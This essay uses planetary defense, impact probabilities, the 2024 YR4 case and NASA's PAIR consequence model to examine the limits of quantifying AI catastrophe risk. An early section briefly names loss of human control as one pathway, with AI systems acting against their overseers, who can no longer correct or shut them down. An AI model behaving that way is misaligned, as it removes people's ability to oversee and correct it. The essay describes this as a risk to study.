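# What Asteroid Risk Assessment Shows About the Limits of Quantifying AI Catastrophe

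## Why compare asteroid risk with AI risk?

Global catastrophic risks are risks of events that would severely damage civilization worldwide. Nuclear war, pandemics, supervolcanoes and asteroid impacts are familiar examples, and artificial intelligence (AI) is a newer one. Asteroid studies often set the threshold for a global catastrophe at the death of a quarter of humanity, while Seth Baum, director of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, tends to set it at the collapse of modern global civilization. *The Challenge of Analyzing Global Catastrophic Risks* (Baum, 2019) traces the scientific study of these risks to the 1940s, when researchers looked at the threat from asteroids and the Manhattan Project examined whether a nuclear detonation could ignite the atmosphere.

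Governments now consider AI and asteroids together. In a report linked to the US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, the research organization RAND (2024) assessed both, alongside nuclear war, pandemics, supervolcanoes and abrupt climate change, and estimated likelihoods and consequences "where feasible". Asteroid impact is reputed to be the best understood risk on such lists. Astronomers can compute an orbit decades ahead, and physicists can work out the energy of a collision, but nobody can compute the behavior of future AI systems in that way. Finding the point where even the asteroid calculation lacks evidence can therefore help readers judge how much to trust an estimate of AI catastrophe.

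### Planetary defense

Planetary defense is the work of protecting Earth from asteroids and comets. NASA (2023) includes every capability needed to detect and warn of a possible impact, and to prevent it or limit its effects. In practice the work has five parts: finding, tracking, assessing, deflecting and civil protection.

Telescopes first have to find the objects because, as Richard Moissl of the European Space Agency explains in Torbet's *The weird, high-stakes plan to save Earth from a world-ending asteroid* (2026), nobody can address a threat without knowing about it. The search covers near-Earth objects, whose orbits bring them within 1.3 times the Earth's distance from the Sun. Astronomers then track each object to work out its path, and assess its size, mass and composition to judge what it would do if it reached Earth.

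Deflection means changing an asteroid's course while it is still far away. NASA tried this in 2022, when its DART spacecraft (Double Asteroid Redirection Test) crashed into Dimorphos, a small body orbiting a larger asteroid. According to Euronews' *Europe's Hera spacecraft begins close inspections of asteroid in planetary defence mission* (2026), the European probe Hera was studying how the collision had changed Dimorphos's course as of November 2026. Civil protection means warning the public and carrying out emergency plans if deflection fails or comes too late. NASA prepares for this with the US emergency agency FEMA.

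Surveys are most complete for the largest near-Earth objects. NASA estimates that about 1,000 are more than a kilometer wide, big enough for an impact to have global effects. Surveys have found roughly 95% of these, and none of those found is a current threat. About 25,000 near-Earth objects are more than 140 meters wide, big enough to devastate a region. NASA's planetary defense officer, Kelly Fast, said in February 2026 that the agency had located about 40% of them (The Washington Times, 2026). The same article noted that, despite the DART test, humanity had no means ready to deflect the untracked ones.

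### AI catastrophe

An AI catastrophe is a global catastrophe that AI systems cause, and it could happen in four main ways. In misuse, a person or group uses an AI system to do mass harm, for example to develop a pathogen. In an accident, a system fails in a setting where the failure can spread, such as a power grid or a military warning network. In loss of human control, AI systems act against the wishes of the people responsible for them, who can no longer correct them or shut them down. In social disruption, many systems each work as designed but together undermine the institutions or the economy that a society depends on.

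Progress in AI has made the likelihood of an AI catastrophe a practical question. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported that the length of the tasks these systems can complete, mostly in software, was doubling about every 3.6 months (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, November 2026). Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved a model that fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026), and that six companies had agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by the end of the year (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026). To judge a safeguard, auditors and companies need some idea of how likely a harm is and how large it would be.

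### What risk means

Those two quantities belong to a definition that comes from engineering. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, describe a risk analysis as the answer to three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? Each possible event gives a triplet: a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and its consequence *x*. The risk is the whole set of triplets:

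R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …}

A hazard is a narrower idea than a risk. It is the event or process that can cause harm, such as a flood, an asteroid impact or a dangerous AI capability in use. Kaplan and Garrick give the example of the ocean, which is the same hazard to everyone who crosses it but a far greater risk to someone in a rowboat than to a passenger on a liner.

Disaster researchers use two factors, exposure and vulnerability, to describe how a hazard leads to harm. PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk*, a United Nations reference, lists both alongside hazard. Exposure is the people and things within the hazard's reach. Vulnerability is how easily they are harmed, which an analyst can express as the share of exposed people who would be harmed at a given hazard intensity. For buildings, the measure is the share of their value that would be lost.

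An invented river town shows how the parts combine. Suppose each house, with its contents, is worth €100,000, and two floods are possible. One puts a meter of water into 200 houses, and the other puts three meters into 1,000. The town can estimate vulnerability with the curves in *Global flood depth-damage functions* (Huizinga, de Moel and Szewczyk, 2017), which relate damage to water depth for each continent. The curve for homes in Asia gives a loss of 49% of the maximum at one meter and 87% at three.

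| Flood depth | Chance per year | Houses reached | Share of value lost | Loss if it happens | Chance × loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 1 in 100 | 200 | 0.49 | €9.8 million | €98,000 |
| 3 m | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.87 | €87 million | €87,000 |

A consequence model is any procedure that turns a hazard into an estimate of harm, such as the steps that convert a depth of water into damage in euros. Asteroid analysts use consequence models for blast and heat. At NASA's Ames Research Center, Mathias, Wheeler and Dotson built a model that combines published impact rates with tools for estimating consequences, and runs them over large sets of randomly generated impacts.

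The last column gives each scenario's probability times its loss. The sum of that column is the town's expected loss, €185,000 a year. But the town loses nothing in about 99 years out of 100, and €87 million in the worst year. The deeper flood is a tenth as likely as the shallower one but accounts for almost half of the expected loss.

Expected loss is useful for comparing a dike with a road repair, but the single value doesn't show whether it comes from many small losses or a few enormous ones, as TU Delft's textbook chapter *Definition of Risk* points out. Kaplan and Garrick called "probability times consequence" misleading because it equates a likely nuisance with an unlikely disaster. They preferred a risk curve, which gives the chance of losing at least a certain amount. The town has a 1.1% chance each year of losing €9.8 million or more, and a 0.1% chance of losing €87 million. It could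 budget for its expected loss of €185,000 a year and still never recover from the deeper flood, and that possibility is most of what people worry about with catastrophes.

The result also depends heavily on the vulnerability figure. For the same meter of water in the same 200 houses, the African curve from Huizinga and colleagues gives a loss of €7.6 million, the North American curve €11.6 million and the South American curve €14.2 million. The spread partly reflects real differences between buildings. Many American houses have basements, so damage begins before the water reaches the ground floor. Thin evidence also contributes, since the African curve for homes draws on house types from only two countries, South Africa and Mozambique. The choice of curve can nearly double the estimate, even though floods are common and leave measurable damage.

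### Two kinds of uncertainty

Risk analysts distinguish aleatory uncertainty, which they treat as chance, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from ignorance and which better evidence could reduce. Even if the town knew for certain that the shallower flood comes once in 100 years on average, it would still face aleatory uncertainty about whether the flood will come next year. TU Delft's *Uncertainty Classification* illustrates epistemic uncertainty with a surveyor who has measured a river's width at five points and has to guess the width in between. More measurements would reduce the uncertainty.

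Asteroid risk involves both chance and incomplete knowledge. Analysts treat where an undiscovered asteroid will strike as a matter of chance. For an asteroid already in the catalog, the uncertainty about whether it will strike comes mostly from how precisely astronomers have measured its orbit. *Impact Probability Under Aleatory And Epistemic Uncertainties* (2020) recounts that in December 2004 two monitoring systems gave the asteroid Apophis a chance of a few percent of hitting Earth in April 2029, and that further observations then ruled out that impact.

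A single probability can combine the two kinds in a way that a reader cannot separate. Suppose the town's records are too short to show whether the one-meter flood comes once in 100 years or once in 50, and its engineer thinks the two equally likely. She would put the chance of a flood next year at 1.5%. An engineer in another town, with centuries of good records, might arrive at the same number. Kaplan and Garrick used "frequency" for what repeated trials would show and "probability" for a state of knowledge, and they proposed stating a probability distribution over the possible frequencies. The first engineer's distribution would have separate peaks at 1% and 2%, while the second's would have one narrow peak near 1.5%.

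The difference affects what a decision-maker should do next. *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (National Academies, 2023) advises that when missing knowledge makes a choice hard, it may be worth doing research before deciding, if time and cost allow. Research cannot show which year the flood will come, so the town has to protect itself physically, for instance by raising the dike. The National Academies also caution that more information can increase uncertainty by uncovering sources of doubt that nobody had recognized, which matters for young fields.

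A risk assessment can also miss some events. Critics of an American reactor safety study in the 1970s objected that they were less worried about the accidents it had analyzed than about those its analysts had not thought of. Kaplan and Garrick accepted the point and suggested adding a category called "other", whose probability an analyst would estimate from the fact that nothing in it had happened yet. The method is sound, but it works best with a long record, such as two uneventful centuries for a dike. A few uneventful years are weak evidence about a new technology.

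The probability of a global catastrophe is hard to estimate because modern civilization has never collapsed, so there are no past cases to count. Baum adds that if such a catastrophe had happened, there might be nobody left to record it, a problem known as the observation selection effect. Severity is just as hard to estimate because it depends on how much damage civilization could absorb and what would happen to the survivors if it collapsed. According to Baum, neither is clear.

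### Baum's claim

A year earlier, Baum (2018) had applied this doubt to asteroids in *Uncertain Human Consequences in Asteroid Risk Analysis and the Global Catastrophe Threshold*. Baum surveyed the literature and argued that asteroid collision is probably the best understood global catastrophic risk but is still poorly understood, because so little is certain about what a large impact would do to human societies. This uncertainty concerns Kaplan and Garrick's third question, which asks what the consequences would be.

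Baum's institute concludes that scientists must also have a poor understanding of nuclear war, pandemics and other global risks, since they understand even asteroids poorly. AI is not among its examples, but the reasoning easily extends to it, because if even the best-understood risk is not understood well, AI risk must be understood less well still.

That may be right, but the ranking alone does not prove it. A risk can rank first overall because scientists know its probability well, even if another risk has better evidence about its consequences. Past pandemics left records of deaths and of how societies coped, but no catastrophic asteroid impact has occurred in recorded history. Testing the inference for AI means comparing the two risks one question at a time, starting with how likely an impact is, the question asteroid science answers best.

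## How well can the chance of an asteroid impact be known?

The chance of an asteroid impact can mean either the average rate at which asteroids of a given size hit Earth or the chance that one tracked asteroid will hit on a particular date. The two estimates come from different evidence and are prone to different errors.

### Average impact rates

Astronomers calculate the average impact rate by multiplying the number of near-Earth objects of a given size by the chance that any one of them hits Earth in a year. *NEOMOD 3* (2024), a statistical model of the whole population, estimates that there are 830 objects wider than a kilometer, give or take 60, which is somewhat fewer than NASA's round figure of 1,000. Each has about two chances in a billion of hitting Earth in any year, or one impact every 570,000 to 660,000 years for the whole group. For objects wider than 140 meters, the model estimates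 a population of about 20,000 and an impact every 19,000 to 24,000 years.

The asteroid population is also an estimate. A visible-light telescope measures an asteroid's brightness, and a large dark asteroid can look as bright as a small pale one. These surveys therefore find a disproportionate share of pale objects. The modelers corrected for this with data from NEOWISE, an infrared space telescope that detected the asteroids' heat. Reflectivity was still the largest source of error they could measure, but their totals changed by only about 10% when they varied the method.

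The Moon preserves its craters, which provide a separate check on impact rates estimated from asteroid surveys. *The steady state population of Earth's minoomons of lunar provenance* (2025) compares a survey-based rate of 1.54 impacts by kilometer-sized objects per million years on Earth with a crater-based rate of 0.13 on the Moon, a ratio of about 12. The two bodies' target areas alone would give a ratio of about 13, but Earth's gravity also pulls in objects that would otherwise miss, so the expected ratio is higher. *NEOMOD 3* assumes 20 impacts on Earth for each one on the Moon, and at that ratio the surveys would predict only about 60% of the lunar rate that the craters imply. Even so, the two unrelated methods agree to within a factor of two on the rate of these impacts, which nobody has ever seen.

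The evidence conflicts for objects about 10 meters wide. The population model implies one impact about every 40 years, while counts of fireballs, the flashes of objects breaking up in the atmosphere, imply one about every 10 years. *Decameter-sized Earth impactors* (2025), which uses fireballs seen by US government satellites, finds a gap of roughly a factor of ten. Cheng and Scolnic (2026), in *Asteroids Impacting the Solar System Planets and the Moon. II*, converted four sets of Earth observations to a common size and got rates ranging from one impact every two years to one every 13 or 14 years, which are 2.2 to 21 times the rate in their simulations.

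The cause of the gap is still unsettled, although adding comets from the region of Jupiter to the simulations closed much of it. Small asteroids may also be darker than the population model assumes, which would make them larger than the sizes estimated from their brightness. The dispute matters for local damage but does not extend to kilometer-sized objects, for which the lunar craters support the surveys.

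One impact every 640,000 years means a chance of about 1 in 6,400 in an average century. In the coming century, the danger comes from the roughly 5% of kilometer-sized objects that surveys have not yet found. If those objects have an average chance of hitting Earth, the chance of an impact in the next hundred years is closer to 1 in 130,000. The surveys lowered the estimate about twentyfold by replacing an average with the orbits of individual asteroids.

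### From observations to an impact probability

For a single asteroid, the calculation starts with measurements of its position against the background stars. A good measurement is accurate to about a tenth of an arcsecond, the angle a centimeter covers at 20 kilometers. Software then fits an orbit to the measurements, adjusting the orbit until its predicted positions are as close as possible to the observed ones.

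Every measurement contains some error, so many slightly different orbits fit the observations almost equally well. The software takes a large sample of these orbits and calculates where each would put the asteroid on the date of the encounter, accounting for the gravity of the Sun, the planets and other bodies. The possible positions usually form a long, thin region, because a tiny error in the time the asteroid takes to circle the Sun adds up with each lap, leaving it ahead of or behind its predicted place on nearly the same path. The impact probability is the share of sampled orbits that hit Earth, weighted by how well each fits the observations.

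Suppose the region is a line 800,000 km long on which every position is equally likely. Earth, which is 12,742 km wide, lies somewhere on it.

- The chance of impact is 12,742 ÷ 800,000, or 1.6%.
- New observations halve the line to 400,000 km. Earth is still on it, so the chance doubles to 3.2%.
- The next observations halve the line again, and this time Earth is outside it. The chance is zero.

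The asteroid kept to the same course throughout. Its impact probability rose because the line got shorter while Earth was still on it.

A rise like this is bad news, but the asteroid will still probably miss. If 64 asteroids each start with a 1.6% chance of impact, the first halving of the line will on average rule out 32 of them and double the chance for the other 32. After about six halvings, the line will have shrunk to the width of Earth, and on average one of the 64 will still be on course to hit. So about 31 of the 32 asteroids whose chance doubled will miss. The rise also doesn't mean the original figure was wrong, because each halving is as likely to double the chance as to reduce it to zero, and the average of those two outcomes is the chance the astronomers started with.

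Real regions are denser near the middle than at the ends, so Earth tends to pass through thinner and thinner parts before leaving the region. The probability then falls over several days instead of all at once.

### Asteroid 2024 YR4

That happened in February 2025. Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues (2026) report in *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* that an ATLAS survey telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid on 27 December 2024. Observers announced it 12 hours later, and monitoring systems run by the European Space Agency (ESA), NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and the Italian service NEODyS soon identified a possible impact on 22 December 2032.

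By late January astronomers had plenty of good recent positions for the asteroid, but the few from around the time of its discovery were a weak point. These early positions mattered most because the asteroid had been much closer then. Teams remeasured the early images and searched their archives for older ones. The ATLAS team found a faint, smeared trace of the asteroid from 25 December, which gave astronomers a slightly earlier position for calculating its orbit.

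On 29 January the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), a group of observatories and orbit specialists set up on a UN recommendation, issued a formal notice because the chance of impact had passed 1%. IAWN's *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025) put the chance at 1.3% and the asteroid's width at 40 to 90 meters. It forecast that by April the chance could climb to "a couple tens of percent" but would more likely drop back below 1%.

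| Date | Chance of hitting Earth | Chance of hitting the Moon |
|---|---|---|
| 29 January 2025 | 1.3% | not given |
| 18 February 2025 | 3.1% | not given |
| 19 February 2025 | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| 20 February 2025 | 0.28% | 1% |
| 24 February 2025 | 0.004% | 1.7% |
| After May 2025 | ruled out | about 4% |
| March 2026 | ruled out | ruled out |

The peak of 3.1% was the highest impact probability NASA had ever recorded for an object of that size or larger, according to NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025). It came just after a week when the full Moon made the sky too bright to observe such a faint object. When observations resumed, only large telescopes could see the asteroid. Over the following days, their observations narrowed the region it could pass through until Earth was almost outside it. IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025) put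 the remaining chance of impact at 1 in 26,000. *Coordinated Planetary Defence in action* (Faggioli, Fenucci and colleagues, 2025) reports that on 8 March the monitoring centers formally excluded an impact in 2032.

The Moon was still inside the region, and its chance of being hit rose in the same way. In March 2025 the asteroid became too faint for telescopes on the ground, which would not see it again until 2028. The James Webb Space Telescope could still detect it, and its observations in May 2025 reduced the uncertainty in the asteroid's orbit by a fifth. They left the chance of a lunar impact at about 4%, where it stayed for nine months. Webb photographed the asteroid again on 18 and 26 February 2026, in the faintest detection of a near-Earth object so far.

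de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues (2026), in *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact*, give enough detail for a reader to recompute the 4%. They describe the encounter with one coordinate, measured from Earth. The older orbit put the asteroid at 269,000 km, with a standard error of 23,000 km. To hit the Moon it had to pass between 257,870 and 260,500 km, a window 2,630 km wide. The share of a bell curve centered on 269,000 km that falls inside this window is 4.2%. The new orbit put the asteroid at 280,610 km, with a standard error of just 720 km. The window was now almost 28 standard errors away, and the chance was effectively zero.

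The best estimate had moved by 11,610 km, half the earlier standard error, so the new estimate was well within the range astronomers had allowed for. NASA (2026) explained that the change reflected better precision and that the asteroid's path had not shifted. NASA now expects 2024 YR4 to pass 21,200 km above the lunar surface.

### The Torino and Palermo scales

Astronomers use two scales to rank such cases. The Torino scale, which the International Astronomical Union adopted in 1999, is for the public and runs in whole numbers from 0 to 10. In *The Torino Impact Hazard Scale*, its first full statement, the astronomer Richard Binzel combined the probability of a collision with the object's kinetic energy, which he used as a proxy for the consequences. At level 3 an asteroid has at least a 1% chance of a collision that could cause local destruction, and at level 4 the destruction would be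 regional. Levels 8 to 10 are for collisions that are certain to happen.

2024 YR4 reached level 3 on the Torino scale. Only Apophis has ranked higher, at level 4 for less than a week in 2004. Since 2002, between zero and six asteroids a year have reached level 1 and then dropped to 0 (Stahl, 2025, *How astronomers rank dangerous asteroids (and what that means for you)*). Astronomers reworded the scale after five years of warnings that had often caused controversy (Adler, 2005, *Impact risk scale revised*). In its current description of level 3, NASA states that new observations will most likely bring the asteroid down to 0.

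The Palermo scale is for specialists. Chesley, Chodas and colleagues (2002), in *Quantifying the Risk Posed by Potential Earth Impacts*, designed it to include the time left before the impact, which the Torino scale leaves out. It compares the predicted impact with the background risk, meaning the chance that some other object will deliver at least as much energy before that date:

Palermo value = log₁₀ [ P ÷ (f × T) ], where f = 0.03 × E^(−0.8)

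Here *P* is the impact probability, *T* is the number of years until the impact, *E* is its energy in megatons of TNT, and *f* is the average number of impacts per year with at least that energy. A value of 0 means the predicted impact is as likely as a background one, and a value of −2 means it is a hundredth as likely.

When its estimated risk peaked, the asteroid 2024 YR4 had about a 3.1% chance of hitting Earth roughly eight years later, with an energy of around 10 megatons. The formula gives one background impact of that energy every 210 years, or a 3.8% chance within eight years. The Palermo value is therefore log₁₀ (3.1 ÷ 3.8), or about −0.1. If the background rate is right, even the most alarming asteroid in two decades was slightly less likely to hit than some other asteroid of similar energy was in the same period. That rate dates from 1994 and has the same weakness as the other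 estimates for small objects. If the true rate were a quarter as high, the Palermo value would rise by 0.6, to about +0.5.

Most listed objects are far below this. ESA's *Newsletter December 2026* (2026) reported 2,221 objects with some chance of impact, out of more than 43,000 known near-Earth asteroids. One of the two highest-rated new objects, 2026 WM3, had reached −3.5, about one three-thousandth of the background risk, and its chance of impact was already falling. *How to defuse Earth impact threat announcements* (2010) argues that the public should also hear how often monitoring systems find such threats among new discoveries. A 1% chance sounds different to someone who knows that astronomers are watching thousands of objects.

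Both scales measure severity by energy, not by the number of people at risk. The possible impact sites for 2024 YR4 stretched from the eastern Pacific across Africa to South Asia, and its rating would have been the same over the open Atlantic as over a city. The Torino scale also gives a 0 to every impact below one megaton, even a certain one. The 18-meter object that exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in 2013 was below that limit, but it damaged buildings and sent more than a hundred people to the hospital. The energy estimate for a newly found asteroid is also approximate, since Chesley and colleagues could estimate mass from brightness only to within a factor of about two.

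### Why the probabilities are reliable

The probability of impact can be estimated much more reliably than the severity, largely because the physics is simple. Gravity alone describes the motion of 2024 YR4 well enough to predict its encounter in 2032. The main complication is the Yarkovsky effect, a weak push on an asteroid as its sun-warmed surface gives off heat. De Wit and colleagues found that allowing for it widened the uncertainty by only 5%. Forecasts become less reliable over longer periods, particularly for objects observed for only a few days. *Asteroids Impacting the Solar System Planets and the Moon. III* (2026) calculated an impact in about 260 years for the asteroid 2022 KG1, but warned that seven days of observations could not support a forecast so far ahead.

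Several centers also calculate each probability independently. During the 2024 YR4 alert, ESA, NASA and NEODyS regularly compared the orbits they had calculated, and Faggioli and colleagues report that the results agreed closely despite different methods. This guards against mistakes in software better than against mistakes in data, because all three centers use the same observations. The centers spent much of the alert discussing how much weight to give each measurement. In 2002 Chesley and colleagues conceded that impact probabilities could be wrong by a factor of ten or more, though usually by much less, mainly because nobody knew the measurement errors well enough. Star catalogs and error models have improved since then, but the difference between 1.3% and 1.5% still means little.

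Forecasters can also learn from resolved cases, but the many asteroids that have been ruled out are limited evidence that the calculated probabilities are accurate. Most had a tiny chance of impact to begin with, so nearly all would have missed even if those probabilities had been ten times too high or too low. Only a handful of sizable asteroids have ever had a calculated chance of impact above 1%, too few to show whether one in a hundred such objects hits.

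Better evidence comes from checking where asteroids turn up, as Webb did with 2024 YR4. A few have hit Earth soon after discovery. Calculations in *Asteroids Impacting the Solar System Planets and the Moon. III* reproduced twelve such impacts, generally in good agreement with what observers saw. For the meter-sized asteroid 2023 CX1, *From orbit to ground* (2026) shows that the uncertainty in the predicted impact point shrank from about 9 km to less than 100 meters in the last hours before the asteroid broke up over Normandy. Searchers then found meteorites. The twelve forecasts covered 17 hours on average, so these cases test the method only over hours. The evidence for forecasts years ahead is that known asteroids keep reappearing where their calculated orbits place them.

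Astronomers may be unable to rule out some impacts for a long time. De Wit and colleagues considered a hypothetical 10-meter asteroid on the same orbit as 2024 YR4. Ground telescopes would have lost sight of it in early February 2025, while its chance of hitting Earth was still above 1%, and only the Webb telescope could have ruled out an impact. New surveys will discover many more asteroids of this size, so impact probabilities that remain around 1% for a long time may become more common.

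Finally, forecasting an asteroid's path does not change it. 2024 YR4 was on the same path when NASA announced a 3.1% chance of impact as when it announced 0.004%. People can change an asteroid's path only by physically pushing it, and astronomers can then measure the new orbit, as they did after DART struck Dimorphos. A forecast of a bank run, by contrast, can make the run more likely, because depositors may read it and withdraw their money. Forecasts about AI can also affect what they predict, because developers and regulators can respond to a warning in ways that make it more or less accurate.

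## How is an impact turned into a number of people affected?

A risk estimate combines the chance of an impact with the harm it would cause. NASA estimates the harm using the Probabilistic Asteroid Impact Risk (PAIR) model from its Ames Research Center. PAIR simulates millions of impacts, estimates how many people each would affect, and calculates how often each outcome occurs.

A current example is 2026 PDC27, a fictional asteroid that space agencies are using to rehearse their response before the 2027 Planetary Defense Conference. In the exercise, it is discovered in June 2026. By 1 August it has a 19% chance of hitting Earth on 10 July 2038, according to the mock warning in IAWN's *Update on Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2026 PDC27* (2026). The possible impact points run from the Pacific across the United States, Canada and southern Europe to Turkey.

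### Estimating the energy

PAIR needs six main inputs for each simulated impact: the asteroid's size, density and strength, and the speed, angle and location at which it enters the atmosphere. The orbit gives the speed, about 18 km/s for 2026 PDC27, and links each possible location to an entry angle. The asteroid's own properties are harder to determine. *Introduction to Asteroid Impact Risk Assessment* (Wheeler, Coates and colleagues, 2026) explains that astronomers at first see only a moving point of light. PAIR therefore draws the unknown properties at random from ranges that fit the observations.

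Diameter has a large effect on energy because mass grows with its cube. For a sphere of diameter *D*, density *ρ* and speed *v*, the kinetic energy is:

E = ½mv² = (π ÷ 12) × ρ × D³ × v²

An 82-meter asteroid with a density of 2.2 grams per cubic centimeter and a speed of 18 km/s has an energy of about 25 megatons of TNT, PAIR's median estimate for 2026 PDC27. An asteroid twice as wide, with the same density and speed, would have eight times the energy.

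Uncertainty about the diameter grows in the same way. IAWN's *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2026 PDC27 on 10 July 2038* (2026) opens the exercise with only the asteroid's brightness known, so its diameter could be anything from 30 to 340 meters. The largest possible asteroid is 11 times as wide as the smallest, so at equal density it has more than 1,400 times the energy. In the exercise, the Webb telescope then measures the asteroid's heat, which narrows the diameter to between 75 and 90 meters. Across that range, the energy varies by a factor of only 1.7.

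The energy estimate still ranged from 10 to 50 megatons. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from density, which could be anywhere from 1.2 to 3.7 grams per cubic centimeter, depending on the type of rock and how much empty space the asteroid contains. Measuring the diameter more precisely would not remove this uncertainty. In the 2025 exercise, a spacecraft flew past another fictional asteroid and found it to be 140 to 160 meters wide, but NASA's energy estimate still ranged from 45 to 160 megatons.

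### Breakup, blast and heat

PAIR follows each simulated asteroid down from an altitude of 100 km. Air resistance slows the asteroid, and heat strips material from its surface. The asteroid breaks when the air pressure on it exceeds its strength. Mathias, Wheeler and Dotson's *A Probabilistic Asteroid Impact Risk Model* describes the original version of PAIR, in which each break turns half the mass into a cloud of debris and the rest into two smaller, stronger fragments. These fragments continue until they break too. PAIR places the explosion at the altitude where the asteroid releases the most energy per kilometer.

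Nobody can measure an asteroid's strength from a distance, so Mathias and colleagues used a range in which the strongest asteroids were 100 times as strong as the weakest. Strength affects the altitude of the explosion, and altitude has a large effect on the damage. The original PAIR estimated the size of the damaged area with a formula fitted to nuclear tests:

r = 2.09h − 0.449h²E^(−1/3) + 5.08E^(1/3)

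Here *h* is the altitude of the explosion in kilometers and *E* its energy in megatons. The result, *r*, is the distance in kilometers within which the blast raises the air pressure by at least 4 pounds per square inch (psi), enough to collapse most houses. For 25 megatons the formula gives:

| Altitude of explosion | Distance within which most houses collapse |
|---|---|
| Ground level | 15 km |
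| 7 km | 22 km |
| 12 km | 18 km |
| 16 km | 9 km |
| 20 km | none |

PAIR's most likely burst altitudes for 2026 PDC27 are 12 to 20 km. Of two asteroids with the same energy, one could therefore flatten houses 18 km away while the other flattens none.

The current PAIR uses blast damage maps instead of this formula. Wheeler, Aftosmis and colleagues (2025) explain in *Airburst & Blast Damage Risk Modeling Trends for the PDC25 Impact Scenario* that the maps come from nuclear data below 5 megatons and from computer simulations above 250. PAIR interpolates between those energies, and 2026 PDC27 falls in that range. In their results for a steep entry, a 50-megaton explosion at 7 km did about as much damage as a 600-megaton impact on the ground. They caution that the maps show the range of possible damage better than they predict a particular case.

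A nuclear bomb explodes at one point, whereas an asteroid releases its energy along a path. Some of the asteroid's energy becomes light and heat, but Mathias and colleagues treated all of it as blast energy, partly because simulations showed that a moving source does more damage on the ground than a stationary one of equal energy. They described the result as a worst case.

The heat calculation assumes that between 0.03% and 3% of the asteroid's energy reaches the surroundings as radiation. This hundredfold uncertainty matters little for 2026 PDC27 because heat damages populated areas in only 4.4% of PAIR's simulated impacts, compared with 49.8% for blast. The chance of tsunami damage is negligible because an asteroid this size explodes in the air. The model's separate rule for worldwide effects applies only to much larger impacts.

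### Counting the people affected

PAIR lays the damaged area over a map of the world's population in 2020. It divides the damage into four levels and counts a fixed share of the people at each level as affected. For 2026 PDC27 it combined 5,000 possible asteroids with 5,000 possible orbits, which made 25 million cases. The averages that NASA (2026) published for these cases are detailed enough to reconstruct the result:

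| Damage level | Blast pressure | Average number of people in the zone | Share counted | People affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious: windows shatter | 1–2 psi | 84,600 | 10% | 8,500 |
| Severe: widespread structural damage | 2–4 psi | 39,400 | 30% | 11,800 |
| Critical: most houses collapse | 4–10 psi | 9,800 | 60% | 5,900 |
| Unsurvivable: complete devastation | over 10 psi | 200 | 100% | 200 |
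| Total | | 134,000 | | 26,400 |

The affected population is therefore a weighted count, not the number of deaths or the number of people in the damaged area. Almost a third of it comes from the outermost zone, where windows shatter. The weights are round numbers that express relative severity, not measured injury rates. If PAIR counted 20% of people in the outermost zone instead of 10%, the average would rise from 26,400 to about 35,000.

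The original PAIR used a simpler rule that counted everyone within the 4 psi line and nobody beyond it, on the assumption that survivors inside would roughly balance casualties outside. Under that rule, the same simulated impacts would affect about 10,000 people on average. The choice of definition alone changes the average by a factor of 2.6.

PAIR also counts only the hazard that affects the most people in each case. This avoids counting someone twice if both a blast and a tsunami reach them, but it undercounts if the two reach different people.

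### Why the average misleads

The figure of 26,400 assumes that the asteroid hits Earth. Multiplying it by the 19% chance of impact gives an overall average of about 5,000 people. Wheeler, Coates and colleagues (2026) report both figures in *Impact Risk Assessment*, along with the probabilities behind them:

| People affected | Chance if the asteroid hits | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.2% | 90.5% |
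| Up to 1,000 | 11.0% | 2.1% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 13.3% | 2.5% |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 20.3% | 3.9% |
| 100,000 to 1 million | 4.9% | 0.9% |
| More than 1 million | 0.3% | 0.06% |

The most likely outcome by far is that nobody is affected, because the asteroid misses or explodes over the ocean or empty land. If anyone is affected, the average is about 53,000 people. An outcome near 5,000 is unlikely, so a government that prepared for 5,000 casualties would almost certainly have prepared for something that didn't happen.

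The average also depends heavily on rare cases. About 5% of the simulated impacts affect more than 100,000 people, but these contribute at least 40% of the average. The worst of the 25 million cases affects 3.06 million people. For this reason Mathias and colleagues, like Kaplan and Garrick, preferred to report the chance of exceeding each level of harm. IAWN's mock warning gives a roughly 10% chance that the asteroid will damage a populated region, but no average.

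### From blast pressure to deaths

Estimating deaths requires a vulnerability model like the flood-depth curves, but for the share of people that blast or heat would kill. Rumpf, Lewis and Atkinson (2017) built a set of these in *Population Vulnerability Models for Asteroid Impact Risk Assessment*. Each is an S-shaped curve that is almost flat at low intensity, rises steeply, and levels off once nearly everyone exposed would die. Their central curve for wind is:

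Share killed = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−0.055 × (w − 112)))

Here *w* is the wind speed in meters per second, and half the population dies when *w* is 112. A 4 psi blast produces a wind of about 60 meters per second, which kills 5% of people according to the curve. A 10 psi blast produces a wind of about 130 meters per second, which kills almost three-quarters. PAIR counts 60% of people as affected just above 4 psi, so its count can be much higher than the death toll.

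Rumpf and colleagues combine several effects by multiplying the chances of surviving each one. If 90% of people would survive the wind and 80% would survive the heat, 72% would survive both.

The curves combine records and assumptions. The data on pressure and burns come from a US government handbook on nuclear weapons, and the death rates for burns come from 143,199 American patients. Rumpf and colleagues doubled those death rates because a large impact would overwhelm hospitals. Surveys in Western countries suggested that people spend 13% of the day outdoors or in vehicles. The researchers assumed twice that share for people elsewhere, which gave a world average of 22%.

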